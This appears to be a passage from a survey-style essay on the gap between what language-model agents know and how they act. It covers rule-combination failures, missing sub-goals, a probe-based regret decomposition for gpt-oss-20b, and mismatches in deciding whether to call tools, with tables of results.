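A wrong action after correct answers doesn't prove that a system failed to use what it had read, because the questions may have left out something that mattered. Li and colleagues devised a test for this that doesn't depend on any model's behaviour. They group together all the states that have the same goal, the same rules and the same correct answers. The answers can settle what to do only if at least one action is right in every state in the group:

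G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ G(s₃) ∩ … ≠ ∅

Here G(s) is the set of right actions in state s, and the formula means that these sets share at least one action.

For example, the questions might cover only whether the agent is holding a mug and whether its last action succeeded. The agent should take a dirty mug to the sink and a clean one to the cupboard, but the answers are the same in both states, so they don't determine where it should go. All the states with the same answers have to be compared together, because every pair can share a right action even when no action is right in all of them. This happens if the right actions are a or b in one state, b or c in a second, and a or c in a third.

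The questions about the ordinary test states didn't cover enough to determine the action, so the researchers generated 1,200 new states whose questions did. Each state contained four rules, a default action, and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition held. A history of events established eight yes-or-no facts. The rules mentioned four of them, and the other four each suggested a tempting but irrelevant action.

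JEV almost always answered questions about the four relevant facts correctly, and it chose the right action every time when it received only a list of the facts. But when it had to choose an action from a history containing the same facts, it was right only 79 per cent of the time. In half of its 251 mistakes, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one that also applied. In another 103, it responded to a true fact that no rule mentioned.

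The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they added a system's own answers about the facts to the history and asked it to choose again. In the other, they passed those answers to a short program that applied the rules. The table gives the percentage of correct actions.

| System | History alone | History plus its own answers | Its own answers combined in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
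| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| Clef | 59.3 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.4 | 76.7 | 96.5 |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8 | 93.1 | Not reported |

In the last column, the systems supply only the facts, and the program makes the decision. The high scores there are strong evidence that these systems had read the facts they needed but failed to combine them. The difficulty of the problem is not a good explanation for that failure, because applying four rules in order takes far less computation than finding the best move in chess.

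This failure isn't universal. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly from the history 99 per cent of the time. GPT-6.1 made 86 mistakes, but it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of them. In most of its mistakes, it applied a rule whose condition was false. Giving it its own answers about the facts didn't help, because those answers contained the same misreadings.

### Missing sub-goals

Combining facts in code works when someone has already written down the rules. Many tasks have no written rules, so the agent must decide for itself what to get done first. In the household game, an agent told to put a hot mug on a desk has five sub-goals: find the mug, pick it up, take it to the microwave, heat it and carry it to the desk.

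Li and colleagues took 644 states from this game and added facts to the prompt that asked for an action. These included where the agent had last seen each object it needed, which places it hadn't searched, and whether it had already heated or cleaned the object it was holding. The figures are percentages of correct actions.

| Information added | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 77.5 | 95.3 |
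| Facts needed to plan | 76.9 | 76.9 | 96.2 |
| Next sub-goal | 87.9 | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| Both | 92.9 | 86.2 | 97.2 |

Being given the sub-goal helped JEV about three times as much as being given the facts. It could already answer nearly all the questions about the facts, but it named the right sub-goal in only 67 per cent of states. In 41 per cent of its wrong choices, it had every fact right and the sub-goal wrong.

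Telling a system the sub-goal also gives away part of the answer, so some improvement is to be expected. A system can also choose well without being able to name the sub-goal the benchmark lists. GPT-6.1 named it correctly only 35 per cent of the time but chose the right action in 95 per cent of states. The evidence that JEV lacks sub-goals is stronger because supplying them improved its choices so much.

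Adding facts can make choices worse. In states where the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another, Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 66 per cent of the time without the added facts and 34 per cent with them. The list of unsearched places seems to have led it to look for the missing object when it should have fetched the one it had already seen.

### Dividing regret into two parts

All these tests compare a system's answers to questions with its choices. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to estimate an agent's beliefs from the activity inside its neural network. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key.

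The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input and predict the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. The predictions give a probability q(s) for each possible state s. The researchers also inferred a value g for each state from the model's moves, assuming that it usually moves to states with higher g.

Let g(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. The expected regret of the action the model took is

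Δ = E[ maxₐ′ g(s, a′) ] − E[ g(s, a) ]

where E is the average over states weighted by q. The first term is what an agent could get if it always knew the state before choosing. Adding and subtracting the value of the best single action under uncertainty divides the regret into two parts:

- Belief-action gap: R = maxₐ′ E[ g(s, a′) ] − E[ g(s, a) ]
- Value of perfect information: I = E[ maxₐ′ g(s, a′) ] − maxₐ′ E[ g(s, a′) ]

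So Δ = R + I, where R is what the agent loses by not taking the best action given its beliefs, and I is what it loses by not knowing which state it is in.

As an example, take an agent that considers two positions equally likely:

| Action | Value in first position | Value in second position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Right | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Up | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent knew its position, it would go left in the first and right in the second, for an average of 9. Without knowing, it should go up, which has an expected value of 6. Going right has an expected value of only 4, so an agent that does so has a total regret of 9 − 4 = 5. Of this, 6 − 4 = 2 is the belief-action gap and 9 − 6 = 3 is the value of perfect information.

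Okcu and colleagues compared the moves gpt-oss-20b made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer at once. Averages over 3,194 decisions were:

| | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

By this measure, reasoning brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs, even though the beliefs became less precise. The belief-action gap also fell from 0.316 to 0.199 in states that weren't in the probes' training data.

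The second row is hard to interpret because the rise from 0.214 to 0.314 may mean only that the position was harder to decode from the network's activity just before the model moved. The model could see the whole grid, so it had little reason to be uncertain about its position. The probes identified the exact square 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent afterwards.

The inferred values are uncertain too. In new states, they predicted only 29 per cent of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45 per cent of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Because the researchers inferred the values from the model's moves, a regular mistake can look like a preference. They also inferred separate values for moves made with and without reasoning, so part of the fall in the belief-action gap could come from the change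 in values. The grower's choices among frost tickets posed a similar problem, because they fitted more than one combination of beliefs and values.

A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives a medical example with Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe given one hazardous and one harmless case would rate the hazardous one higher 98.2 per cent of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. These percentages measure different things, so the difference between them exaggerates the gap between what the network contains and what it uses. The probe may also have learned a pattern that plays no part in the model's answers.

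Okcu and colleagues investigated this by changing the network's activity directly, at a place where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Pushing the activity towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Changing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. When they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it whenever it had given its original move a probability below 0.7. Other changes to the network might have worked better, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model didn't use the information.

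### Deciding to use a tool

Reasoning helps more clearly when a model has to look something up. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, such as a search engine or a weather service, and then let it attempt the task freely. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which a model correctly judged what it needed but then acted differently.

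| Model | Tasks that need tools | Tasks that need none |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 43.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B with reasoning | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 45.5 | 33.7 |

The researchers also subtracted the rate of the opposite mismatch, in which a model judged wrongly but acted correctly, to see which kind was more common. When Qwen3-235B used reasoning, this difference fell from 42.6 to 2.0 points on tasks that need tools, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 64 to 98 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before acting, but it still had a difference of 44.5 points.

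Reasoning didn't stop models from using tools they had said they didn't need. Part of the increase in the last column comes from better judgement, because a model that judges more tasks correctly has more chances to act against a correct judgement. But better judgement doesn't explain the whole increase. When Qwen3-235B correctly judged that a task needed no tool, it still called one 22 per cent of the time without reasoning and 81 per cent of the time with it. It got most of these tasks right anyway. Some of these calls may not be mistakes, since checking a known fact can be sensible when a search takes little time and a wrong answer would be serious.

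### Failures that remain unexplained

Missing sub-goals account for many of JEV's errors in the household game, and failures to combine facts account for most of its errors in the generated states. Neither problem explains the 37 per cent of JEV's errors in the household game, and 48 per cent of Clef's, in which the system answered every question correctly, including the one about the sub-goal, and still chose the wrong action.

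Li and colleagues found another example in customer service. They changed one entry in a customer's record so that company policy required a different response. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly. But Clef changed its response in only 22 per cent of cases, and even Qwen3.8-27B, the best of the four, did so in only 57 per cent.

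Systems may answer correctly but act wrongly because a direct question draws attention to a fact they overlook when choosing an action. This would fit the results on the generated states, where adding a system's own answers to the history often helped. But in a sample of 2,783 ordinary states, adding the answers improved most fast systems' accuracy by only 2 to 5 percentage points, and listing the questions without the answers produced most of that improvement.

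The explanation fits Gemma 2's behaviour in the bandit task even less well, because the model had written out the scores just before choosing. Schmied and colleagues found that the model strongly favoured buttons that had already given high rewards, and that training can weaken this tendency in smaller models. They didn't establish why the model so often followed this tendency despite calculating correctly. Okcu and colleagues report three cases in which gpt-oss-20b chose to walk into a wall, although it answered correctly when they asked whether the way was blocked.
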